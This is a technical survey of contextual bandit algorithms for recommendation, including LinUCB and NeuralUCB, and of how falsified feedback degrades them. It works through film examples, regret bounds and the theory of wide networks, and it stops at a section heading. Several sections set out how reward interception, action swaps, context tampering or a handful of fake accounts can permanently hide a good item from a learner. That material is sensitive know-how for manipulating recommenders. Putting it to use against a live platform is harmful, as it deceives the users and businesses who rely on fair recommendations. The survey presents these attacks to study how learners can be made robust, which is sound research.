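# Robust contextual bandit algorithms for recommendation and their weaknesses under false feedback

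## Contextual bandits in recommendation and how their feedback can be falsified

A contextual bandit is a learning algorithm for repeated choices under uncertainty. In each round it receives a description of the situation, picks one option, and gets a score for that option. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing a row of machines finds out what a machine pays only by playing it. Recommendation fits this pattern because a news site or film service has to pick a few items from a large and changing stock and can judge its picks only by clicks and ratings. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied the idea to a news module on Yahoo's front page. On a log of more than 33 million events, its algorithm, LinUCB, got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored information about the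 user.

Clicks and ratings come from outside the recommendation system, so anyone who can fake them can influence what it learns. A robust bandit algorithm keeps choosing well when part of its feedback is false. How hard that is depends on what the attacker can change, what they can observe, and whether they act before or after the algorithm chooses.

### The loop of context, choice and reward

Suppose a film service has one viewer and three films: a drama, a comedy and a western. Each film is an *arm*. At the start of a round, the learner receives a *context* for each arm, a vector of numbers that describes the viewer and the film, such as viewing history, genre and running time. The learner shows one film. The viewer rates it, and the service rescales the rating to a number between 0 and 1, called the *reward*. The learner stores the context, the film and the reward, updates its estimates,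 and starts the next round. The number of rounds, $T$, is the *horizon*.

A bandit observes a reward only for the film it shows. If it shows a viewer the comedy tonight, it does not observe how that viewer would have rated the drama. A prediction model trained on a fixed table of ratings has no influence over which ratings are in the table, but a bandit's choices determine which ratings it collects, so a bad estimate can prevent it from collecting the data that would have corrected it. A bandit therefore has to *explore* by showing films that look second best to learn more about them, even though the viewer may enjoy them less.

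*Regret* measures how well a learner strikes this balance. Suppose the viewer would on average give the drama 0.8, the comedy 0.6 and the western 0.3. Each showing of the comedy then costs 0.2 and each showing of the western costs 0.5. If $h(x)$ is the true expected reward for context $x$, $x_t^*$ the context of the best film in round $t$, and $x_t$ the context of the film the learner showed, then

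$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ h(x_t^*) - h(x_t) \right].$$

A good learner's regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the learner keeps repeating its mistakes.

The regret sum uses the rewards as they were before any tampering, since a fake five-star rating does not mean that a viewer was satisfied. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, instead defined regret using the falsified rewards. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the right choice depends on the application, for instance on whether a platform counts a fake ad click as income. The two versions of regret differ by at most a constant times the total amount of falsification.

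### The UCB rule and LinUCB

An upper confidence bound (UCB) learner estimates each arm's reward and adds an *exploration bonus*, which is large when the learner has little relevant data on that arm. It then shows the arm with the highest total. An arm can be chosen because its estimated reward is high or because the learner has little data on it. In the second case, showing the arm provides more data, which lowers its bonus.

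LinUCB assumes that the expected reward of arm $a$ is a linear function of its context, $x^\top \theta_a$, with an unknown coefficient vector $\theta_a$. It fits the coefficients by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. For each arm the learner keeps a matrix and a vector, summed over the past rounds in which it showed that arm:

$$A_a = I + \sum x x^\top, \qquad b_a = \sum r\,x, \qquad \hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a.$$

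The identity matrix $I$ is the penalty. In each round the learner shows the arm with the highest value of

$$p_a = x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}.$$

The square root is large when few past contexts for this arm resembled the present one. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the learner explores. Li and colleagues give a theoretical value, $1+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$, for a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and add that it may be too cautious, so that a tuned value can earn more clicks. (NeuralUCB keeps this structure but puts a neural network in place of the linear formula.)

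With one viewer whose context is always the number 1, the calculation reduces to simple arithmetic. After $n$ ratings with sum $S$, the estimate is $S/(n+1)$ and the bonus is $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$.

### How three false ratings remove a good film

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, the learner begins by showing each film three times, and ratings have no random variation, so every honest rating equals the film's average. Now suppose someone intercepts the drama's three ratings of 0.8 and replaces each with 0.

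| Film | True average | Score after three honest ratings | Score after the falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 0.8 | 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 | 0.00 + 0.50 = 0.50 |
| Comedy | 0.6 | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Western | 0.3 | 0.225 + 0.50 = 0.725 | 0.725 |

The falsification makes the learner show the comedy next instead of the drama. As the comedy's ratings accumulate, its bonus shrinks and its score approaches 0.6 but always stays above it. The drama's score stays at 0.50 because a film's score changes only when the learner shows it, so the learner never shows the drama again. Twelve honest ratings would be enough to raise the drama's estimate to the comedy's true average, but the learner never collects any. The regret over the next thousand rounds is at least 200, even though the falsifier did nothing after the drama's third rating.

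*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) writes the damage as a separate term in the ridge estimate. If an adversary changes the $i$-th reward by $c_i$, the coefficients shift by $A^{-1}\sum x_i c_i$. Here the shift is $-2.4/4 = -0.6$, which is the drop in the table. With realistic contexts, the shift also affects viewers whose ratings were never falsified, because the drama has one set of coefficients for all viewers.

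The outcome of this example depends on $\alpha$. At the theoretical value for 95% confidence, about 2.36, the larger bonus leads the algorithm to recommend the drama again in round 24. If the falsifier has gone by then, honest ratings start to correct the estimate; otherwise, the falsifier has to give false feedback again to prevent this. More exploration therefore makes an attack more laborious, but it also means the algorithm recommends the western on more evenings.

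Many UCB rules also let the bonus grow slowly with time. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) attacks a version that adds $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t / N}$ to an arm's average, where $N$ counts the arm's ratings and $\sigma$ measures the noise. Under such a rule the learner eventually tries every arm again, but the wait can be very long. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, a rival film's average has settled at 0.6, and someone has pushed another film's recorded average down to zero. Even ignoring the rival's own bonus, the learner won't recommend the second film again until about round 3,000 if it has 50 recorded ratings, or about round 8.9 million if it has 100. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that once an arm's average lies far enough below a rival's, the learner with high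 probability does not choose that arm for a number of rounds exponential in $N$.

The early rounds are the most vulnerable to false feedback. Lykouris and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that permanently discards an arm once its estimated reward falls clearly behind. Corrupting a number of initial rounds proportional to $\log T$ is enough to make it discard the best arm.

### What an attacker may change

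The interception above is a *reward attack*, which requires access to the channel between viewer and learner. Jun and colleagues note that large systems choose items, collect feedback and update the model in separate places, and that someone could alter a reward where the system matches it to the chosen item or where it sends the pair to the learning module.

In an *action attack*, the attacker changes the item shown but not the rating. The learner picks the drama, the attacker makes the service show the western instead, the viewer honestly rates it 0.3, and the learner records 0.3 for the drama. Liu and Lai introduced this attack in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020) and consider it harder to carry out than a reward attack because the attacker can influence the reward but not set it. The film example supports this. Three swaps leave the drama with a score of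 0.725, compared with 0.50 after three false zeros, and the learner returns to it once the comedy has collected 53 ratings. A swap cannot make a film look worse than the worst film available. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) extended the attack to learners that use context.

A *context attack* alters the features before the learner chooses. The viewer's rating is genuine, but the learner records it with false features. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, did this to LinUCB by enlarging the context vector whenever the learner was about to show an item the attacker wanted to suppress. Because the reward stays the same while the context grows, the learner estimates a smaller coefficient for that item. If the attacker doubles the drama's context from 1 to 2 in its three showings, the same genuine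 ratings of 0.8 produce a coefficient of 0.37 instead of 0.60, and the drama's score at its true context drops to 0.65, well below the comedy's. The paper suggests that malware on a user's computer could carry out the attack on a real system by rewriting the browsing history.

Zeng and colleagues object that most of this assumes too much access. Nobody outside a restaurant platform can overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers, but anyone can open accounts. In their model the attacker adds *whole injected records*, each a pair of an item and a rating, and cannot change genuine ones. The fake ratings must lie in the normal range, such as one to five stars. Unlike the interceptor, this attacker can rate any item, including items the learner did not show. Suppose the drama has its three honest ratings of 0.8 and fake accounts add zeros. Each zero lowers the average and also shrinks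 the bonus, since the learner counts it as one more observation. Five zeros bring the score to exactly 0.60, and the comedy's score always stays above that, so five accounts are enough to hide the drama from a learner with these settings. Their analysis covers bandits without context features, as this example effectively does, and the learners they study accept every record unchecked.

### What the attacker sees and when it acts

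Attackers in this literature differ widely in what they know. Jun and colleagues' attacker sees the chosen arm and the true reward in every round but, like the learner, has to estimate the arms' true averages. Garcelon and colleagues' context attacker needs full knowledge of the learner's state, because it computes which item LinUCB would choose from a given context. In *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Telikani and Gandomi (2026) design AdvBandit, whose attacker sees only contexts and chosen arms and builds its own model of the learner from them. Bogunovic and colleagues assume the most knowledgeable adversary, who knows the true coefficients and even the random noise in each reward. Such an adversary is unrealistic, but the assumption is useful for a defender because a guarantee that holds against this adversary also holds against anyone who knows less.

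An attacker may act before any learning takes place. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018), small changes to stored rewards make a learner trained on them choose a target item for a target user. A context attacker acts within the round but before the learner chooses an item. A reward attacker can act after the choice, when it knows which item the learner showed. An attacker can inject records at any point.

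Bad feedback can come from noise, rule-based corruption or an adaptive attacker. *Noise* is the ordinary scatter in people's reactions. It has no preferred direction, so it averages out, and the bonus covers it in the meantime. If users had clicked on the drama with probability 0.8, chance alone would have produced three misses in a row 8 times in 1,000. *Rule-based corruption* has a direction but doesn't respond to what the learner does. Lykouris and colleagues describe bots that repeatedly search for a competitor's advertisement and never click on it, which makes it seem unpopular. They also describe a restaurant beside a building site, where honest customers give poor ratings for a while without intending any harm. An *adaptive attacker* watches the learner and chooses each falsification accordingly. It can stop once the drama has disappeared and start again if the drama comes back, so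 it makes few changes, whereas most of a fixed rule's changes would be unnecessary. Jun and colleagues proved that the total change the attacker has to make can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the horizon.

The adversary in Lykouris and colleagues' model is adaptive in that it knows all the learner's past choices, but it must fix its changes for the current round before the learner picks an arm. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, call this a medium adversary. They call an adversary strong if it acts after seeing the learner's current choice, and weak if it ignores the learner altogether.

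### Two ways to count the corruption

Theorems about robust learners need a measure of how much falsification took place. For an adversary that moves after the choice, He and colleagues add up the changes to the rewards the learner actually received. If $c_t$ is the change in round $t$, the *corruption level* is

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |c_t|.$$

In the first film example, $C = 3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$. An adversary that has to commit before the choice must prepare a change $c_{t,a}$ for every arm $a$, and the stricter measure, from Lykouris and colleagues, charges it for the largest of them whether or not the learner shows that arm:

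$$C' = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a |c_{t,a}|.$$

Four rounds show the difference.

| Round | Change prepared for drama / comedy / western | Film shown | Added to $C$ | Added to $C'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 / 0 / 0 | Drama | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 / 0 / 0 | Comedy | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 / 0 / 0.3 | Western | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.4 / 0 | Comedy | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | 2.8 |

In any row, the change to the film shown cannot exceed the largest change to any film in that row. Adding up the rows gives $C \le C'$ for any number of rounds. The two are equal only if the learner always shows the film with the largest change. Both measures are in current use. *Robust Neural Contextual Bandit against Adversarial Corruptions*, by Qi, Ban and colleagues, uses $C$, while *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) uses the maximum over arms.

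Wang and colleagues warn that the difference between $C$ and $C'$, where $C \le C'$, can be substantial. Suppose an attacker wants the drama to look bad over a million rounds, and the learner shows it in 100 of them. An attacker who moves after the choice lowers the rating by 0.8 in those 100 rounds, for a total corruption of 80. One who has to commit beforehand, and cannot predict the choice, must prepare the change in all million rounds, for a total of 800,000. A learner can exploit this by choosing partly at random, which makes its next choice hard to predict, but randomness does not help against an attacker who sees the choice first. A regret bound in terms of $C$ against the attacker who moves second therefore also covers the one who moves first, but the reverse does not follow, so two theorems that both give regret "linear in the corruption" can offer quite different guarantees.

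## How neural-UCB learners estimate rewards and explore

LinUCB can raise or lower a film's score only in proportion to each feature. If a viewer likes films of about 100 minutes and dislikes both shorter and longer ones, no single coefficient on running time describes that taste. A neural network can fit such a curve, but the learner then needs a new exploration bonus, because LinUCB's bonus relies on the linear formula. Some early designs used all but the last layer of a network to turn contexts into better features and ran a linear bandit on top. They did well in tests but had no regret guarantee. Zhou, Li and Gu proposed NeuralUCB in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019). It computes the bonus from the gradient of the whole network, and they proved a regret bound for it.

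### One round of NeuralUCB

The network $f(x;\theta)$ estimates the reward for a context $x$, where $\theta$ is the vector of the network's $p$ weights. Each hidden layer has $m$ units, a number called the network's *width*. Each of these is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. One network serves all the films, whereas LinUCB kept separate coefficients for each.

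At the start of a round the learner computes two things for each arm: the estimate $f(x;\theta)$ and the gradient $g(x;\theta)$. The gradient lists how much the estimate would change if each weight moved slightly, and it takes the place that the context had in LinUCB's bonus. If two films have similar gradients, retraining moves their estimates together, so a rating of one is informative about the other. The learner also keeps a $p \times p$ matrix, summed over the films it has shown:

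$$Z_{t-1} = \lambda I + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i<t} g(x_i;\theta_{i-1})\,g(x_i;\theta_{i-1})^\top.$$

It then shows the arm with the highest score

$$U = f(x;\theta_{t-1}) + \gamma_{t-1}\sqrt{g(x;\theta_{t-1})^\top Z_{t-1}^{-1}\,g(x;\theta_{t-1})/m}.$$

After receiving the reward, the learner adds the shown film's gradient to $Z$ and retrains the network. Training goes back to the initial random weights $\theta_0$ and takes $J$ steps of gradient descent on

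$$L(\theta) = \frac12\sum_{i\le t}\left(f(x_i;\theta)-r_i\right)^2 + \frac{m\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

The second term penalises weights for moving away from their starting values. Zhou and colleagues choose those values in two mirrored halves whose outputs cancel, so the untrained network returns zero for every context. Their formula for $\gamma$ depends on the noise level, the desired confidence and the determinant of $Z$, but they use a tuned constant in their experiments.

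### A round with three films

The smallest network that shows the mechanism has one hidden unit: $f(x) = v\max(0,\,w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$. In this example, the drama has context $(1, 0)$, the comedy $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the western $(0, 1)$, and the current weights are $w=(0.8, 0.3)$ and $v=1$. When $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is positive, the gradient with respect to $(w_1, w_2, v)$ is $(v x_1,\; v x_2,\; w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$. We also assume that $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, and that the learner has so far shown only the drama, three times, with the same gradient each time.

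| Film | Estimate | Gradient | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 0.80 | (1, 0, 0.80) | 0.263 | 1.063 |
| Comedy | 0.72 | (0.6, 0.8, 0.72) | 0.452 | 1.172 |
| Western | 0.30 | (0, 1, 0.30) | 0.515 | 0.815 |

The learner shows the comedy, although the drama has the higher estimated reward. The comedy's exploration bonus is smaller than the western's because the comedy's gradient overlaps more with the drama's, so the learner has already learned something about the comedy from the drama's ratings.

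Adding the comedy's gradient to $Z$ lowers the comedy's bonus to 0.335. It also lowers the western's bonus from 0.515 to 0.400, though the learner has never shown the western. The drama's bonus hardly changes. (These figures are for the moment before retraining changes the gradients.)

### Why a very wide network behaves like linear regression

For weights close to their starting values, calculus gives the approximation

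$$f(x;\theta) \approx g(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0),$$

because the untrained network returns zero. If this were exact, the network would be a linear model with fixed features $g(x;\theta_0)$. Training would be ridge regression, and NeuralUCB would be a linear UCB learner with $p$ features.

The network's width $m$ keeps the weights close to their starting values. With ratings between 0 and 1, the untrained network's loss after $t$ rounds is at most $t/2$. Training only lowers the loss, so the penalty term cannot exceed $t/2$ afterwards, which gives $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert \le \sqrt{t/(m\lambda)}$. In a wide network, each weight moves very little, but the many small changes together alter the output enough to fit the ratings.

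As the width grows, the product $g(x;\theta_0)^\top g(x';\theta_0)/m$ for any two contexts converges to a value that does not depend on the random initial weights. The function that gives this value is the *neural tangent kernel*. Its values for all pairs among the $TK$ contexts of a run ($K$ arms in each of $T$ rounds) form a matrix $H$. Zhou and colleagues prove that in a wide enough network some weight vector $\theta^*$ satisfies $h(x) = g(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta^*-\theta_0)$ at all of these contexts. Because $\theta^*$ exists, the proof can treat an arbitrary reward function as linear and reuse the theory of linear bandits, even if the learner never finds $\theta^*$.

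The proof requires networks far too wide to use in practice. One condition requires the width $m$ to exceed a multiple of $T^7$, which is $10^{28}$ for 10,000 rounds. Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments with 20 and 100 units, and they say the requirement is probably much stricter than necessary. They also tested a version that does ridge regression on the fixed features $g(x;\theta_0)$, the learner closest to the theory, and it had higher regret than NeuralUCB. The network's practical advantage therefore seems to come partly from how the gradients change during training, but these changes must stay small for the proof to hold.

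That advantage was considerable in their tests. On artificial tasks with four arms, 20 features and rewards based on a square or cosine function, LinUCB failed to learn the reward function in nearly every case. A learner that used the same kind of network but explored by occasionally picking a random arm did better than LinUCB and worse than NeuralUCB. The comparison on real data used four classification data sets, in which each class is an arm and the learner earns a reward for choosing the correct one.

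### Effective dimension and the regret bound

A linear UCB learner with $d$ features has regret of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. Putting the number of weights $p$ in place of $d$ would give a useless bound, since $p$ is usually larger than $T$. NeuralUCB's bound uses the *effective dimension* instead:

$$\tilde d = \frac{\log\det(I+H/\lambda)}{\log(1+TK/\lambda)}.$$

The numerator is the sum of $\log(1+\lambda_i/\lambda)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $H$. Each eigenvalue measures how much the gradient features vary in one direction. An eigenvalue adds an appreciable amount to $\tilde d$ if it is much larger than $\lambda$ and almost nothing if it is much smaller.

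In an example with 10,000 rounds, four arms and $\lambda=1$, $TK$ is 40,000. If all the variation is split equally among 20 directions, each with an eigenvalue of 2,000, the effective dimension is about 14. If the same total variation is split equally among 40,000 directions, each with an eigenvalue of 1, the effective dimension is about 2,600.

Write $D=\tilde d\log(1+TK/\lambda)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and with enough training steps, the regret is at most of the order

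$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{D}\,\left(\nu\sqrt{D-2\log\delta}+\sqrt\lambda\,S\right), \qquad S \ge \sqrt{2\,\mathbf h^\top H^{-1}\mathbf h}.$$

Here $\nu$ measures the noise and $\mathbf h$ is the vector of true expected rewards for all $TK$ contexts. The number $S$ is large when the rewards vary in directions where the features hardly vary. If $S$ stays bounded, the bound is $\tilde O(\tilde d\sqrt T)$, where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors.

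Without constants and logarithms, the bound is 1,400 in the first case above and 260,000 in the second. Regret over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000, so the second figure guarantees nothing. The first also exceeds that limit, at about 23,000, once the theorem's constant and logarithms are included with $\nu=0.5$. The bound describes how regret grows over long horizons and gives little information about a run of this length.

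### Can the bound grow as fast as T?

Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, argue that NeuralUCB's assumptions do not keep the effective dimension small. The proof assumes that every eigenvalue of $H$ is at least some $\lambda_0>0$. All $TK$ of them then contribute, and

$$\tilde d \ge TK\,\frac{\log(1+\lambda_0/\lambda)}{\log(1+TK/\lambda)}.$$

If $\lambda_0/\lambda$ stays fixed while $T$ grows, $\tilde d$ grows almost in proportion to $T$, and the bound grows faster than $T$. A larger $\lambda$ would shrink $\tilde d$, but the bound also contains $\sqrt\lambda\,S$, which would then increase. Deb and colleagues show that no choice of $\lambda$ avoids the problem when the ratio $\lVert\mathbf h\rVert/\sqrt\kappa$ does not shrink with $T$, where $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$ divided by the smallest. The bound is then at least linear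 in $T$. The same happens when $\mathbf h$ has at least a constant inner product with every eigenvector. (Their explicit example, a reward vector at 45 degrees to every eigenvector, works only in two dimensions, because the squared cosines have to add up to one. The general conditions do not depend on it.)

This result is about NeuralUCB's regret bound. The algorithm's actual regret may be much smaller, and the argument does not include a run in which that regret grows linearly.

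The usual reply is that real contexts vary less than the worst case. Zhou and colleagues noted that $\tilde d$ cannot exceed the dimension of the kernel's feature space and that it grows only logarithmically with $T$ in several special cases. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which uses a neural bandit in training language models, also notes that $\tilde d$ can stay bounded when the kernel matrix has low-dimensional structure. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), where the learner receives preferences between options instead of ratings, assumes that $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$ and so gets regret that grows more slowly than $T$.

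With a fixed number of features, unit-length contexts crowd together as the rounds accumulate, so $\lambda_0$ has to shrink. The network width that the proof requires grows with $1/\lambda_0^4$, so the many tiny eigenvalues needed for a small effective dimension also mean that the network must be very wide.

Deb and colleagues instead drop the bonus. Their algorithm, NeuSquareCB, picks an arm at random, and an arm is less likely to be picked the further its estimate falls below the best one. Each arm except the best has probability $1/(K+\gamma\cdot\text{gap})$, and the best gets the remaining probability. With the estimates in the table above and $\gamma=20$, it would show the drama 71% of the time, the comedy 22% and the western 8%. Its regret bound, $\tilde O(\sqrt{KT})$, does not depend on the effective dimension. In tests on six data sets, where new examples came more often from the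 class that a learner was getting wrong, a related algorithm, NeuFastCB, had lower regret than NeuralUCB and the other baselines on all six. The proofs rely on small random perturbations of the network's output, which Deb and colleagues left out of these experiments.

### Relatives of NeuralUCB

*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) keeps the gradient matrix but replaces the bonus with a random draw. For each arm, the learner draws a reward from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's estimate and whose variance comes from the gradients, then shows the arm with the highest draw. If each film's standard deviation equals its bonus in the three-film example, the comedy's draw beats the drama's about 44% of the time.

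Neural-LinUCB, introduced in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020), explores only in the last layer. It trains the hidden layers to produce features and computes a LinUCB bonus from the output of the last hidden layer, so the matrix used for the bonus is only as large as that layer. But the regret bound has an extra term for the gap between the rewards and what the network can represent. *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2024) tightens the bound's main term by using the noise variance of each round, which helps when some ratings are much noisier than others. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) extends this approach to preferences between pairs.

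EE-Net trains one network to estimate an arm's reward and a second to predict how much the learner could gain, relative to that estimate, by exploring the arm. *A Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Approach to Network Bottleneck Identification* (2022) describes a third function that combines the two outputs and picks the arm.

The learner in *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards* (2022) explores by perturbing rewards, without a separate exploration step. Each round, it adds random noise to the recorded rewards, retrains, and shows the arm with the highest estimate. Arms with few ratings get erratic estimates, so they sometimes rank highest. Drawing fresh noise for the whole history every round takes about 50 million draws over 10,000 rounds. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2025) avoids this redrawing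 by keeping several networks, each with its own fixed noise, and picking one at random each round. Ten networks would need 100,000 draws. The paper's analysis assumes the same arms in every round, so it is a poor fit for a recommender whose items change.

| Learner | Regret bound without corruption | Main condition or cost |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | $\tilde d\sqrt T$ | Gradient matrix over all weights |
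| Neural Thompson Sampling | $\tilde d\sqrt T$ | Same matrix |
| Neural-LinUCB | $d\sqrt T$ plus representation error ($d$ = last-layer features) | Last layer must capture the rewards |
| EE-Net | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ | Contexts drawn independently from one distribution; stores all past networks |
| Reward perturbation | $\tilde d\sqrt T$ | Fresh noise for the whole history each round |
| Neural ensemble sampling | $\tilde d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | Several networks; fixed arm set |
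| NeuSquareCB | $\sqrt{KT}$ | Positive smallest eigenvalue of $H$ |

All of these bounds omit logarithmic factors. The ensemble bound is the most sensitive to the effective dimension $\tilde d$, since it becomes linear in $T$ once $\tilde d$ grows like $T^{1/3}$.

Other recent variants change the feedback but keep the exploration rule mostly the same. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025) proves a bound for a NeuralUCB learner whose rewards arrive late, and *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) applies the same linear approximation to logistic rewards, the usual model for clicks.

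### Computing cost and the usual shortcuts

The matrix $Z$ has $p^2$ entries. In a test on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, Zhou and colleagues used contexts with 7,840 features and a network with 100 hidden units, which makes 784,100 weights. A full matrix would have about 600 billion entries and need roughly 2.5 terabytes at four bytes each, so they kept only the diagonal.

Using only the diagonal ignores how gradient components vary together. In the three-film example, it would raise the drama's bonus from 0.263 to 0.342, but the learner would still show the comedy.

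Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm as written restarts from $\theta_0$ and trains on the whole history in every round. Zhou and colleagues retrained every 50 rounds on the artificial tasks and, after round 2,000, every 100 rounds on the real data, using small random batches. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) also uses the last trained weights between retrainings. Qi and colleagues continue training from the previous weights. Retraining is the bottleneck even for the perturbation method, which needs no gradient matrix. According to *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023), companies have made little use of Neural Thompson Sampling because it requires so much computation.

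A third shortcut replaces the full gradient with the output of the second-to-last layer. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) uses this shortcut in the baselines it calls NeuralUCB and NeuralTS. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026), which chooses workflows for language-model agents, describes NeuralUCB's matrix as having the size of the last layer. It reports that NeuralUCB did worse on its task than a hybrid of a network and a linear UCB bonus. An experiment on "NeuralUCB" may therefore use a full-gradient, diagonal or last-layer learner. These compute different bonuses, so a robustness result for one may not hold for another.

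### Where one false rating enters

Suppose the viewer rates the comedy 0.6 and someone changes the rating to 0. The false rating directly enters the training loss, where the gradient of the comedy's squared error is proportional to the estimate minus the rating. With an estimate of 0.72, that difference is 0.12 for the true rating and 0.72 for the false one, so the false rating makes the gradient six times as large.

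Neither $Z$ nor the formula for $\gamma$ contains a reward, so showing the comedy shrinks its bonus whatever rating comes back, and the bonus does not grow again if later ratings contradict the false one.

In the wide-network limit the effect on the estimates has a simple formula. The weights are close to $\theta_0 + \bar Z^{-1}\bar b/\sqrt m$, where $\bar Z$ is the gradient matrix computed at $\theta_0$ and $\bar b$ sums the gradients multiplied by the rewards. A change of $c_i$ to one reward shifts the estimate for context $x$ by

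$$\frac{1}{m}\,g(x;\theta_0)^\top\bar Z^{-1}g(x_i;\theta_0)\,c_i.$$

This is the ridge-regression shift that He and colleagues gave for linear learners, with gradients in place of contexts. If the gradients in the example stay fixed, the false zero lowers the comedy's estimate by 0.27, the drama's by 0.07 and the western's by 0.29, but leaves the bonuses unchanged. The western's estimate falls the most because the western has no ratings of its own to limit the change.

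In a network of ordinary size, retraining also changes the gradients, so the false rating affects the bonus. This effect can be isolated with one gradient-descent step of size 0.5 on the comedy's rating alone, leaving out the older ratings and the penalty. The comedy's bonus is then 0.318 after an honest rating of 0.6, but 0.241 after the false rating of zero. $Z$ is the same in both cases, but the false rating makes the weights smaller, which shrinks the gradients. The false rating therefore lowers both the comedy's estimated reward and the bonus that would lead the learner to test that estimate.

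A second false zero with the same step would make the weight $w_2$ negative. The hidden unit would then output zero for the western, and the film's gradient and bonus would also be zero, even though it has no ratings. In a network with hundreds of units, a film's bonus would not fall to zero so abruptly, and in other cases a false rating could raise a bonus.

Qi and colleagues warn that small changes to the rewards can drastically change a ReLU network's gradients, which they treat as a main difficulty in analysing corruption. The lemmas that Zhou and colleagues use bound this change, but the bound shrinks only as $m^{-1/6}$, where $m$ is the network's width, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it requires a network 64 times as wide.

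A false rating also influences $Z$ indirectly in later rounds, because it affects which films the learner shows and therefore which gradients it adds to $Z$. Retraining only every 100 rounds delays all these effects until the next retraining.

Several related algorithms are more directly exposed to false ratings. EE-Net's exploration network learns from the rewards, so a false rating changes its estimate of where exploration is useful. NeuSquareCB and the perturbation learner explore according to their reward estimates, so a false rating that shifts an estimate also shifts their exploration.

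### Repeated items and the arm-separateness assumption

The requirement that every eigenvalue of $H$ be at least $\lambda_0>0$ is met as long as no two of the $TK$ contexts are parallel, as Zhou and colleagues note. Papers on neural bandits call this condition *arm separateness*. Deb and colleagues observe that all earlier regret bounds for neural bandits assumed it, and theirs do too.

A recommender breaks it easily. If the same viewer is a candidate for the same film on two evenings and no feature has changed, the two contexts are identical. With the diagonal scaled to 1, their part of the kernel matrix is

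$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is then zero as well, so $H^{-1}$ in the definition of $S$ does not exist and the required width, which contains $1/\lambda_0^4$, is infinite. Anyone who can put items into the candidate pool can bring this about on purpose by submitting the same item in two rounds, without touching a single rating.

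The adversary can stop the proof of low regret from applying before it falsifies any feedback. The algorithm still runs, because $Z$ contains $\lambda I$ and always has an inverse, and repetition alone does not mislead the learner.

Exact copies are also harmless to the theory if the proof handles them differently. Two identical contexts have the same expected reward, so the second adds no new condition for $\theta^*$ to satisfy. In their analysis of R-NeuralUCB, a version of NeuralUCB built to withstand false rewards, Qi and colleagues therefore compute a kernel matrix from the distinct contexts only. They also include only the arms that matter for regret: those the learner chose, the best ones, and those a learner with uncorrupted rewards would have chosen. The matrix then covers at most $3T$ contexts instead of $TK$, and its smallest eigenvalue is positive again.

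An adversary who alters a feature slightly before resubmitting an item creates a near-copy of the original context. If the two contexts have a kernel value of 0.99 instead of 1, the eigenvalues of their part of the matrix are 1.99 and 0.01. Under Zhou and colleagues' condition, lowering $\lambda_0$ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the required width by 100 million. Qi and colleagues' width condition also depends on the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue, so near-copies can still push the required width far beyond that of any real network.

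## Proofs that an attacker can steer an unprotected learner

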